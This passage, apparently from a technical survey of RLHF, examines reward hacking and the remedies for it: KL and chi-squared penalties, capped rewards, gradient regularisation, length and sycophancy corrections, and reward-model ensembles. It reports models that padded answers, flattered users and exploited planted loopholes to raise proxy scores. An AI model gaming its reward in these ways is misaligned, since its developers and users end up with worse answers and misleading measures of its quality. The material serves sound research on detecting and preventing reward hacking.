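The KL penalty increases as the policy changes the probabilities of responses, but if a few responses have enormous scores, the policy can raise its average reward a great deal without changing many probabilities. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. They show that whether the penalty fails in this way depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

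A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive number a,

e^(ax) · P(error > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are examples, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Consider a policy that copies the reference policy except that it writes responses scoring above t with probability c/t. Those responses add at least about c to its average reward, however large t is. For large t, the KL divergence is about

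(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(score > t) )

where P is the probability under the reference policy. As t grows, c/t shrinks in proportion. With a light tail, the logarithm grows at least in proportion to t, so the cost doesn't vanish. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly, and the cost falls towards zero. The table shows this for c = 10, using a power law in which P(score > t) is 1/t³ and an exponential tail in which it is e⁻ᵗ.

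| Score threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, average reward rises by at least about 10 points. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as small as you like. If the enormous scores come from errors, this policy is no more useful than the reference policy, because nearly all its responses are the same as the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

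The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and in the last row the reference policy would write a suitable response once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Training could still reach such a policy gradually if somewhat strange responses score well and lead to stranger ones.

Holding the KL divergence at a target doesn't remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it hacks and how extreme the hacks are. To raise its average reward at the same KL divergence, it can make the hacks more extreme and offset the added divergence by hacking less often or giving up improvements in quality. Once hacks supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses much less reward than hacking less often. They think the policy is likely to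 give up quality, but they don't prove it.

### Light tails and independent errors

The theory is more encouraging when errors are light-tailed. A limit on the KL divergence then also limits the average reward, and the gain in reward shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero, provided that true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and that true value has no upper limit.

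This conflicts with the gold-model experiments, where quality peaked and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think the reason is the independence assumption, under which a useless answer is no more likely than an excellent one to receive an inflated score. Keyword stuffing violates this assumption because the words that inflate the score also displace the answer.

Requiring errors to average zero at every level of quality isn't enough either. In their counterexample, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one point of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. A score of 6 then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a lucky error, because a truly excellent answer worth 6 turns up about once in a billion. As the required score rises, the expected true value stays finite. (The paper gives its limit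 as 0, but it works out at 1, the top of the mediocre range.)

### Tests of open reward models

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal except for Starling's on random tokens, where one outlier made the result ambiguous. The Llama texts matter more because a real reference policy doesn't write random tokens.

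Random samples reveal little about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the team also searched for high-scoring text with an algorithm designed to find adversarial prompts. The highest-scoring sequence it found scored 2.2377, against an average of 0.3329 for Llama's ordinary responses. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7.

Suppose a policy outputs this sequence 1% of the time and matches Llama otherwise. Its KL divergence from Llama is 0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01), or 13.35 nats. The reward gain is 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. The paper gives 0.02571 because it adds the two scores instead of subtracting them. With either figure, the KL penalty outweighs the gain unless β is very small. For a gain of 0.019, β would have to be below about 0.0014. Best-of-n sampling with the same KL divergence would pick the best of about 1.7 million responses.

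These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. The results also describe the total score rather than the error, and they can't show that errors are independent of quality. A developer can run the same test on a new reward model with little compute, since the whole study took about 13 hours on a single GPU.

### Bounding each response's reward

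A ceiling on the reward of each response blocks catastrophic Goodhart completely. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, as it does after a sigmoid, a response that the policy writes once in 100,000 times can add at most 0.00001 to the average. For rewards in this range, a standard inequality limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.0003 allows a gain of at most about 0.012. The log-sigmoid also blocks catastrophic Goodhart because it has a ceiling, even though it has no floor.

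Bounding the average reward rather than each score does not prevent the failure. If one response in 100,000 scores a million, it adds 10 to the average, and the sigmoid of 10 is 0.99995. The policy gets almost the maximum reward while hardly moving. Kwa and colleagues point out that this objective makes things worse, because with no more reward to gain, the policy does best by reducing the KL divergence, so every near-optimal policy is about as useful as the reference policy. Developers therefore have to apply the sigmoid or the cap to each score before averaging over a batch.

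The bound is a drawback when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose clipped reward would not distinguish huge gains or losses from moderate ones. A chat response rarely has such extreme value, so the objection is weaker for ordinary RLHF.

### What the penalty costs

The KL penalty penalizes useful changes and exploitation alike. In the earlier example, raising the share of replies that open with "Okay" from 1% to 60% produced a KL divergence of 2.1 nats, and the same increase in replies that open with a direct answer would produce the same divergence. If the reference policy already opens 10% of its replies with flattery, raising that share to 60% produces only 0.75 nats, so the policy can amplify a common bad habit for about a third of the penalty it would incur for learning a rare good one.

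When the reward is accurate, the penalty mostly hinders training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed almost no difference. When a weak judge model supplied the reward instead, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty but reached 55.5% with one. Several recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, but that does not support dropping it when a learned reward model supplies the score.

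### Charging more for large departures

A penalty can spare moderate changes if it rises faster for extreme ones. *Correlated Proxies* proposes the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the policy's responses. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference policy to write a response, that response counts as 4.6 in the KL average and 99 in the chi-squared average. At 10,000 times as likely, it counts as 9.2 and 9,999. In the power-law example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

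The paper derives the size of the penalty from how good the proxy is. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward on the reference policy's responses, and ρ its correlation with the true reward there. The objective is

average proxy reward − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − ρ²)

If this penalised reward is higher than the reference policy's average, the true reward has risen too. A better proxy has a higher ρ and needs a smaller penalty. The earlier three-response example, with a good response A and an exploit C, has a ρ of 0.81 and a λ of 0.59. The table compares two extreme policies with the reference policy, using the same weight for both penalties.

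| Policy | Gain in proxy reward | After KL penalty | After chi-squared penalty | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes A | 1.35 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Always writes C | 4.35 | 1.64 | −1.50 | −1.59 |

The exploit still scores best under the KL penalty, but the chi-squared penalty rules it out because the reference policy produces C only 1% of the time. A real team would have to estimate ρ from careful ratings of SFT responses. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any policy has a positive penalised gain.

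*Correlated Proxies* also changes the penalty to measure divergence between the states and actions that each policy visits, which it estimates with an extra network. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies take in the same state, but small differences in action can add up to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step let glucose drift far out of the healthy range. The best policy trained with the new penalty had a true return of −47.6 (in thousands), against −72.6 for the reference policy and −73.4 with the usual KL penalty.

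For a chatbot that writes one reply per prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states, so only the choice of divergence matters. The RLHF experiment measured true reward with a gold reward model and used five random seeds. At the best coefficient for each, the chi-squared penalty reached a median true reward of 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.27. The reference policy scored 16.37 and unpenalised training 9.16. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them is too small to show which is better. The choice between comparing actions and comparing visited states may matter more for agents that use tools over many turns.

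### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues start instead from the idea that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy makes the reward drop. They subtract a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the training objective, which steers training towards flatter regions. They estimate the extra term by computing the gradient twice, at the current parameters and at a point slightly further along the gradient. This gradient regularisation changes the policy update but not the reward each response receives.

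They first tested an indirect version, reference resets, which keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy. In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. One round of training multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), so i rounds multiply it by e^(ir/β), which is the optimum for a single round with a coefficient of β/i. But in their test with a 1-billion-parameter model, no fixed β matched the resets. They attribute the difference to continuing to train after the reward has levelled off, when the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses.

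The models were trained to summarise Reddit posts, and a gold reward model provided both the training preferences and the evaluation. Resets raised the win rate against the dataset's reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for that policy model, from 68.5% to 76.4% for one with 2.8 billion parameters, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smallest Qwen model. They made almost no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

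For general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The team tuned the strength of each method separately and stopped each run early. Gradient regularisation ran without a KL penalty.

| Model size | SFT model | No limit | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
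| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

When a judge model supplied the reward on the mathematics problems, gradient regularisation reached 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the KL penalty. Under the rule-based reward, gradient regularisation also avoided the drop in performance that the penalty caused, reaching 56.2% with the smaller model. It adds little computation, because generating responses takes far longer than updating the policy.

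Gradient regularisation can miss errors in a flat reward, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. If a reward model overrates all padded answers, small changes to the policy hardly alter the reward, and regularisation may even favour those answers. In Ackermann and colleagues' judge experiment, the gradient grew when hacking began, but for the same reason a small gradient does not prove that a run is free of hacking.

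### Restricting the direction of updates

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) limit the directions in which the parameters may move. They briefly fine-tune the model on clean examples and use a matrix decomposition to find the main directions in which its weights changed. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along the top one, five or ten of these directions, rather than adding a term to the reward.

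They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a planted loophole, and measured true reward with the loophole removed.

| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| One direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
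| Ten directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All the runs used a KL penalty (β = 0.001), but it didn't prevent the collapse. Gradient regularisation only delayed it, whereas Ackermann and colleagues reported more favourable results. Allowing the model to move in more directions gave it more room to learn but also let it start using the loophole sooner.

Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary. It covers one model, one task and a loophole that they could remove from the clean examples. Developers have no such clean version of a flawed reward model. They could take the trusted directions from SFT data instead, but the restriction might then block improvements that the SFT data doesn't contain. Nobody has yet shown how the restriction performs against a learned reward model.

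### Training for fewer steps

The crudest limit is to stop training early. DeepSeek did this with the preference reward for R1. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic throughout, but the team added general instructions and preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. In a run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

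The team had already built that reward model carefully, using 66,000 comparisons. They had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the order randomised, kept only clear preferences, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. Balancing the lengths removed one known shortcut, but the policy still exploited the reward model. The KL penalty added little protection. Its coefficient was 0.001. In the first stage, whose settings the final stage mostly kept, the team also replaced the reference policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never limited the total distance from the starting model.

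*DeepSeek-R1* doesn't compare different lengths for the preference phase, so 400 steps is one team's judgement rather than a tested optimum. The number is also of little use for other runs, because how far a policy moves in 400 steps depends on the learning rate, batch size and reward scale. A team copying the method should find its own stopping point with an independent measure of quality, and record the KL divergence there as well as the step count.

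## Penalising a flaw that is already known

Limits on how far a model can move during training hold back good changes along with bad ones. When developers can name and detect a flaw, they can penalise only that flaw and leave the rest of the score unchanged. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls the exploitation of surface features the most common form of reward hacking, and researchers have studied length more than any other such feature. Length is also easy to penalise because software can count tokens exactly.

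### How much of the gain was length

By 2023 several teams had noticed that RLHF made answers longer, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in proxy reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). They sorted responses from the SFT model and the policy by length into 20-token bands and compared average rewards within each band, where length could explain little of any gain.

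They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length, 1 − |n/L − 1|, where n is the number of tokens and L is a target between 120 and 250. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the resulting responses with the SFT model's.

| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
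|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A judge's preference for long answers can't fully explain the last column. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight SFT responses, the WebGPT and RLCD answers were longer than those from the length-only policy but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training towards a length seems to have also made the text more descriptive. They suspect that the KL penalty was responsible, since it discourages padding with repetition. Without the penalty, the length-only win rates for these two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

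### Seven attempts to remove the effect

The team tried seven remedies, four of them in PPO and three in the reward model or its data. One of the four was a length term:

shaped reward = r(x, y) + (1 − n/N) · s

N is a length that the developers don't want the policy to exceed, and s is a running standard deviation of the rewards. With this length penalty, the reward never rose during training on WebGPT and Stack. Variants that penalised only the tokens past a threshold failed in similar ways. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average output from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

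The other changes to PPO also shortened answers, but with drawbacks. Tripling β to 0.12 cut the WebGPT average to 120 tokens and gave a 45% win rate against ordinary PPO. Standardising the rewards gave 128 tokens and a 49% win rate on WebGPT, but only a 41% win rate on RLCD. Leaving overlong outputs out of the updates worked only on WebGPT.

The best result came from balancing the Stack comparisons so that the preferred response was shorter as often as it was longer, by any given amount. The policy trained on the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. The same balancing left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly changed the correlation between score and length. These reward models had probably learnt little besides length, which would also explain why PPO stalled when a penalty cancelled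 the reward for length.

### Newer reward models can err the other way

Developers have since worked on this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of current rankings. They used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The unpadded correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. An unbiased model would prefer the padded and unpadded correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

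All five models were biased by answer length. An older one, built on DeBERTa, picked the correct answer at near chance when answers were of ordinary length, but at a high rate when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers.

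A length penalty would make such a model worse, so the first step is to find out whether the bias favours long or short answers. Developers can adapt this test to their own prompts by asking a language model to pad a few hundred answers without adding content, scoring both versions, and dividing the difference in score by the number of added tokens. The correlation between length and score is less informative, because longer answers may also contain more content.

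### One charge for every token

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount α for each of the response's n tokens:

shaped reward = r(x, y) − α · n(y)

The covariance of this reward with length is Cov(r, n) − α · Var(n), so the correlation disappears when α = Cov(r, n) / Var(n). But Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the covariance can keep changing as the policy's responses change, so they treat α as a constant to tune.

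Even a well-tuned constant α can be wrong for particular prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model wrongly adds 0.03 points per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing for the rest. Someone asks for the capital of Australia. One response answers in 10 tokens and another stretches the same fact to 210. The padded response scores 2.7 points more and has 200 extra tokens, so the plain answer scores higher after the penalty only if α exceeds 2.7 / 200 = 0.0135.

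Someone else asks how to change a tyre. A complete answer takes 420 tokens, while a 120-token answer leaves out where to put the jack and when to loosen the nuts. Both are longer than 100 tokens, so they receive the same undeserved bonus, and the complete answer's lead of 3 points is genuine. The penalty reverses their order when

α > (r_long − r_short) / (n_long − n_short) = 3 / 300 = 0.01

No value of α ranks both pairs correctly. At 0.0135, the plain answer about Australia only ties with the padded one, while the inadequate tyre instructions already beat the complete ones by 1.05 points. The KL penalty doesn't change the α at which the order flips, but it determines how strongly the policy favours the higher-scoring answer. With a β of 0.1, the shaped reward would divide the reference policy's odds of giving the complete answer rather than the inadequate one by e^10.5, or about 36,000.

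### Charging only beyond a limit

Developers can protect long answers up to a point by charging only for tokens beyond a limit n₀:

shaped reward = r(x, y) − α · max(0, n(y) − n₀)

With a limit of 450 tokens, the complete tyre instructions are not penalised, but neither is the padded answer about Australia. A fixed limit can stop runaway length, but it does not discourage padding below the limit.

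The limit can also vary with the prompt. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) trains a model to name the emotions in a recording, and one of its penalties uses the number of emotion words in the correct answer as the limit. Beyond that limit, the reward is divided by one plus the number of extra words, so one extra word halves it. For open-ended questions, which have no answer key, developers could use the length of a reference response from the SFT model, if they trust that model to produce answers of suitable length. They should also avoid applying this kind of penalty to raw reward-model scores, which can be negative, because halving a score of −4 raises it to −2.

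### Estimating what length earns

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the bias from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is the sum of a sound reward and a bonus that depends only on length. For a response of length n, they fit a straight line to the scores of other responses, giving more weight to those of similar length. The line's value at n, written r̂(n), is what a response of that length typically earns, and they subtract it:

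calibrated reward = r(x, y) − r̂(n)

This locally weighted regression needs no new labels and no retraining. It took 30 seconds on one processor to calibrate 300,000 responses.

The team applied the method to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one is known to be better. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced the correlation only to 0.21, partly because reward models use different scales and one weight can't suit them all. Combining the penalty with the regression raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and no model lost more than about one point.

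Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated scores to choose training pairs for DPO. In one set-up with Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.0% with the original scores to 50.5%. The fixed penalty raised it to 48.4%, over three-quarters of that gain.

The method assumes that, on average, long answers are no better than short ones. Where thorough answers are better, the regression subtracts the reward for thoroughness too. It also pools responses to different prompts, while reinforcement learning chooses between responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues warn that a correction fitted to pooled data may not work for that choice. For example, if the prompts that call for long answers have high arbitrary constants in their scores, the regression will count those constants as part of the length bonus. Fitting it to centred rewards and centred lengths avoids this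 problem. Developers would also have to refit the regression during training as the policy's responses change.

### Taking length out of the reward model

*ODIN* removes length while the reward model is still learning. The model gets two output layers, or heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L), and its training combines three losses:

ranking loss: −log σ( (r_Q + r_L for the chosen response) − (r_Q + r_L for the rejected one) )

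length loss: |ρ(r_Q, n)| − ρ(r_L, n)

orthogonality loss: |W_Q · W_L|

The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the sum of the heads. In the second line, ρ is the correlation across a batch, so the loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. The third line pushes the two heads' weight vectors, W_Q and W_L, towards a right angle. The team fixes the size of these vectors because otherwise shrinking the quality head's weights to zero could lower the last two losses. They then discard the length head and train the policy on r_Q. This changes the reward model, so it isn't strictly shaping, but it has the same effect as subtracting a learned length penalty from the full score.

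On OpenAssistant conversations, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Chen and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter policies in many configurations and plotted GPT-4's judgments of them against average response length. At every length above 210 tokens, which is slightly below the SFT model's average, the best ODIN policies beat the best policies trained on an ordinary reward model. This was despite a larger search for the ordinary reward model, which included reward clipping and length penalties. Eight students who compared responses of similar average length also preferred ODIN's. However, a reward model without a length bias can still have other flaws, and ODIN collapsed after one epoch in a later comparison by Fu and colleagues.

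Both ODIN's length loss and the fixed penalty account only for a linear relation between length and reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) allows the relation to take any shape. The method first trains an ordinary reward model. It then trains a small network, whose only input is the length of a response, to output a number r̂ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. Finally, it continues training the reward model on the usual loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, which penalises whatever the small network can predict from length. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so that the small network is refitted to the length effects that remain.

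The fitted curve resembled the invented one in the tyre example. Scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Beyond that point, a fixed penalty per token keeps subtracting points for tokens that did not raise the score. The table gives the results with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Length-controlled win rate, best of 8 | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Average tokens, DPO |
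|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed charge | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Non-linear fit | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% | 174 |

The drop in the first column may not mean the model's judgement got worse, since a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% there and 0% in the next column. The non-linear fit also had the highest win rates with Gemma2-9B. But Zhao and colleagues didn't run PPO, which they considered too resource-intensive and too sensitive to its settings. Picking the best of eight responses moves the policy only 1.2 nats from the reference policy, so the table is weak evidence of how the reward model would hold up under long training. They also acknowledge that people often have good reason to prefer a detailed answer, in which case zero correlation with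 length is the wrong target.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee instead generate training pairs of responses designed to separate content quality from verbosity. If this succeeds, nobody has to choose a penalty weight, which was also the appeal of balancing the data for Singhal and colleagues.

### Lists and repetition

The regression works for anything that software can count. Huang and colleagues applied it to the headings, lists and bold phrases in a response. Correcting for the number of lists raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.9 points on average, less than correcting for length did. As with length, a correction for the average case can be wrong for a particular prompt, such as a request for a recipe, which needs a list.

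Verbatim repetition is a safer target, since few good answers need much of it. A developer might penalise the share of four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones in the response, with exceptions for code and song lyrics. The policy can avoid this penalty by repeating itself in different words. In *AffectGPT-R1*, the policy learnt to list many emotion words. The metric ignored synonyms, so near-duplicates did not lower the score, and every extra word was another chance to match the correct answer. A check for repeated phrases would have missed this, but the penalty for excess words covered it.

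### Subtracting a reading of sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them against the evidence. No word count reveals it, so a penalty needs a detector that can take in meaning. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, built one from the reward model's own activations. They trained a single-layer probe to separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses, and subtracted its score S from the reward:

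shaped reward = r(x, y) − α · S(x, y)

Trained only on survey questions, the probe learnt to treat all agreement as sycophancy, including agreement that the earth is round. The researchers therefore added film reviews for which the right verdict was known, and labelled an answer sycophantic only when the user and the model were both wrong. Two further sets of open-ended questions brought the total to just 398 examples. The chosen probe classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly.

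To set α, they sampled 32 responses to each of a set of prompts about poems and chose the value at which the penalty's typical spread across responses to one prompt was 0.75 times the reward's. The reward therefore typically varies more than the penalty, whatever their original scales. This method doesn't estimate how much extra reward the reward model wrongly gives sycophantic responses, so the penalty could still be too small to remove the incentive.

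To test the result, the researchers asked for comments on a poem three times: with no opinion from the user, after "I really like the poem", and after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged whether the comments were more positive when the user gave an opinion than when the user gave none. For Starling-LM, an openly available model trained with RLHF, they were more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it. Without sycophancy, the two rates would be about equal.

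The researchers then had another model generate up to 32 responses per prompt and picked the highest-scoring one under each reward. As the number of responses grew, the gap between the two rates widened with the original score of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but narrowed with the penalised score. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

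Best-of-32 sampling moves the policy only 2.5 nats, and nobody in this study trained a policy against the probe. A PPO run would move the policy much further and could produce flattery that the probe did not learn to recognise from its 398 training examples. The gap also measures only whether comments change with the user's opinion. In the poem data, the non-sycophantic examples were simply more neutral, so a policy might score well on the probe by giving bland feedback on every poem. Papadatos and Freedman leave the question of any loss in general performance to later work.

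Fein and colleagues used a related method and had less success with sycophancy. They find a direction p in the reward model's final activations h and delete it before the output layer computes the score. If that layer is linear with weights w, and p has length 1, the new score is

w · h − (w · p)(p · h)

This is the original score minus the probe reading, p · h, multiplied by a penalty weight of w · p. With this weight, which follows from the model itself, the score no longer depends on the reading. The method reduced biases about length, expressed uncertainty and the position of an answer, without significantly lowering accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench. It worked less well on sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues conclude a single direction doesn't capture well. The two studies used different probes, reward models and tests, so they don't settle whether a probe penalty would work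 in a full training run.

### Answers that become too short

If α is too large, the policy learns to leave things out. A shorter answer also doesn't necessarily address the question better. One policy that Fu and colleagues trained on unshaped scores was asked to compare the cost of holidays in the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and it responded with a long description of Caribbean travel. A length penalty would shorten the description, but it would not reward the policy for including the prices.

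Some rewards favour shorter answers even without a penalty on length. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a model for text and images whose accuracy reward rose in training while its answers grew steadily shorter and were often incomplete. Adding a length term based on the shortest correct response in each group stopped the answers from getting shorter.

Rewarding length encourages padding. *Chart-RVR* (2025) gave models a bonus for longer reasoning while training them to reason about charts, and some earned it by printing blank lines or repeating themselves. It then gave half the bonus at 100 tokens and the rest at a higher threshold, and gave no reward to responses with more than five line breaks in a row.

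GRPO's division by the standard deviation can give even a tiny length penalty a large effect. If four responses to a prompt have equal scores and lengths of 200, 210, 220 and 230 tokens, the advantages run from 1.34 for the shortest to −1.34 for the longest, almost regardless of the penalty's coefficient α. On prompts where the reward model scores all responses equally, the policy then learns mainly to be brief.

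### When another fault takes its place

A penalty can also reduce the flaw it targets while a related flaw grows. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps, using a KL coefficient β of 0.02 and a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They repeated each setting with four random seeds. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the responses also expressed more confidence, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model had to answer in its own words. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused these changes.

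Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence. Reward models do tend to score confident answers higher. In Fein and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer came with an expression of doubt. But the length penalty could have this effect even if the reward model scored confident and doubtful answers equally, because expressing doubt adds words. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about ten tokens, for which the higher penalty deducts 0.8 points.

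A calculation illustrates this second route. Suppose the reference policy writes long, hedged answers 40% of the time and short, confident ones 40%, with 10% for each of the other two combinations. The reward model gives one point for a long answer and nothing for confidence. With β = 1, the best policy is confident 36% of the time. A one-point penalty on long answers cancels the bonus and returns confidence to the reference level of 50%. A two-point penalty raises it to 64%. In the experiment, too, the penalty pushed confidence above its original level, which would fit a penalty larger than the bias. The reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues had tested, and several of those already undervalued long answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

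Few others have looked for such substitution. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another or overcorrecting. Most papers test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish these outcomes, even if the evaluators know the true quality of every response in it. The outcomes differ only in the responses that a policy writes, or that best-of-n sampling selects, under the corrected reward.

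They recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness. Best-of-n sampling provides a first check that takes little compute. Developers can sample 32 responses per prompt, select the best with and without the penalty, and compare the two selections on each of these measures. Including prompts that need long answers will reveal a penalty that is too large. Even a small shift at this stage deserves attention, since reinforcement learning will produce a much larger one in the same direction.

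## Penalising scores the reward model is unsure of

Developers can only penalise a flaw such as excess length or flattery once somebody has noticed it. Scoring each response with several reward models can sometimes help them catch an overrated response without knowing what is wrong with it. Each model has its own accidental errors, so a high average score is less trustworthy when the models disagree widely. Training makes these errors matter more because it reinforces the highest-scoring responses, which are more often overrated than underrated.

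### Two ways to charge for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two conservative ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k from an ensemble of k reward models. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the mean r̄:

minimum: shaped reward = min(r₁, …, r_k)

variance penalty: shaped reward = r̄ − λ · (1/k) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

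The table applies both to invented centred rewards from five models, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Exploit | 7.0, 1.0, 4.0, 0.5, 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |

The plain average favours the exploit by a full point, while the minimum and the variance penalty both favour the ordinary response. The variance penalty reverses the order only if

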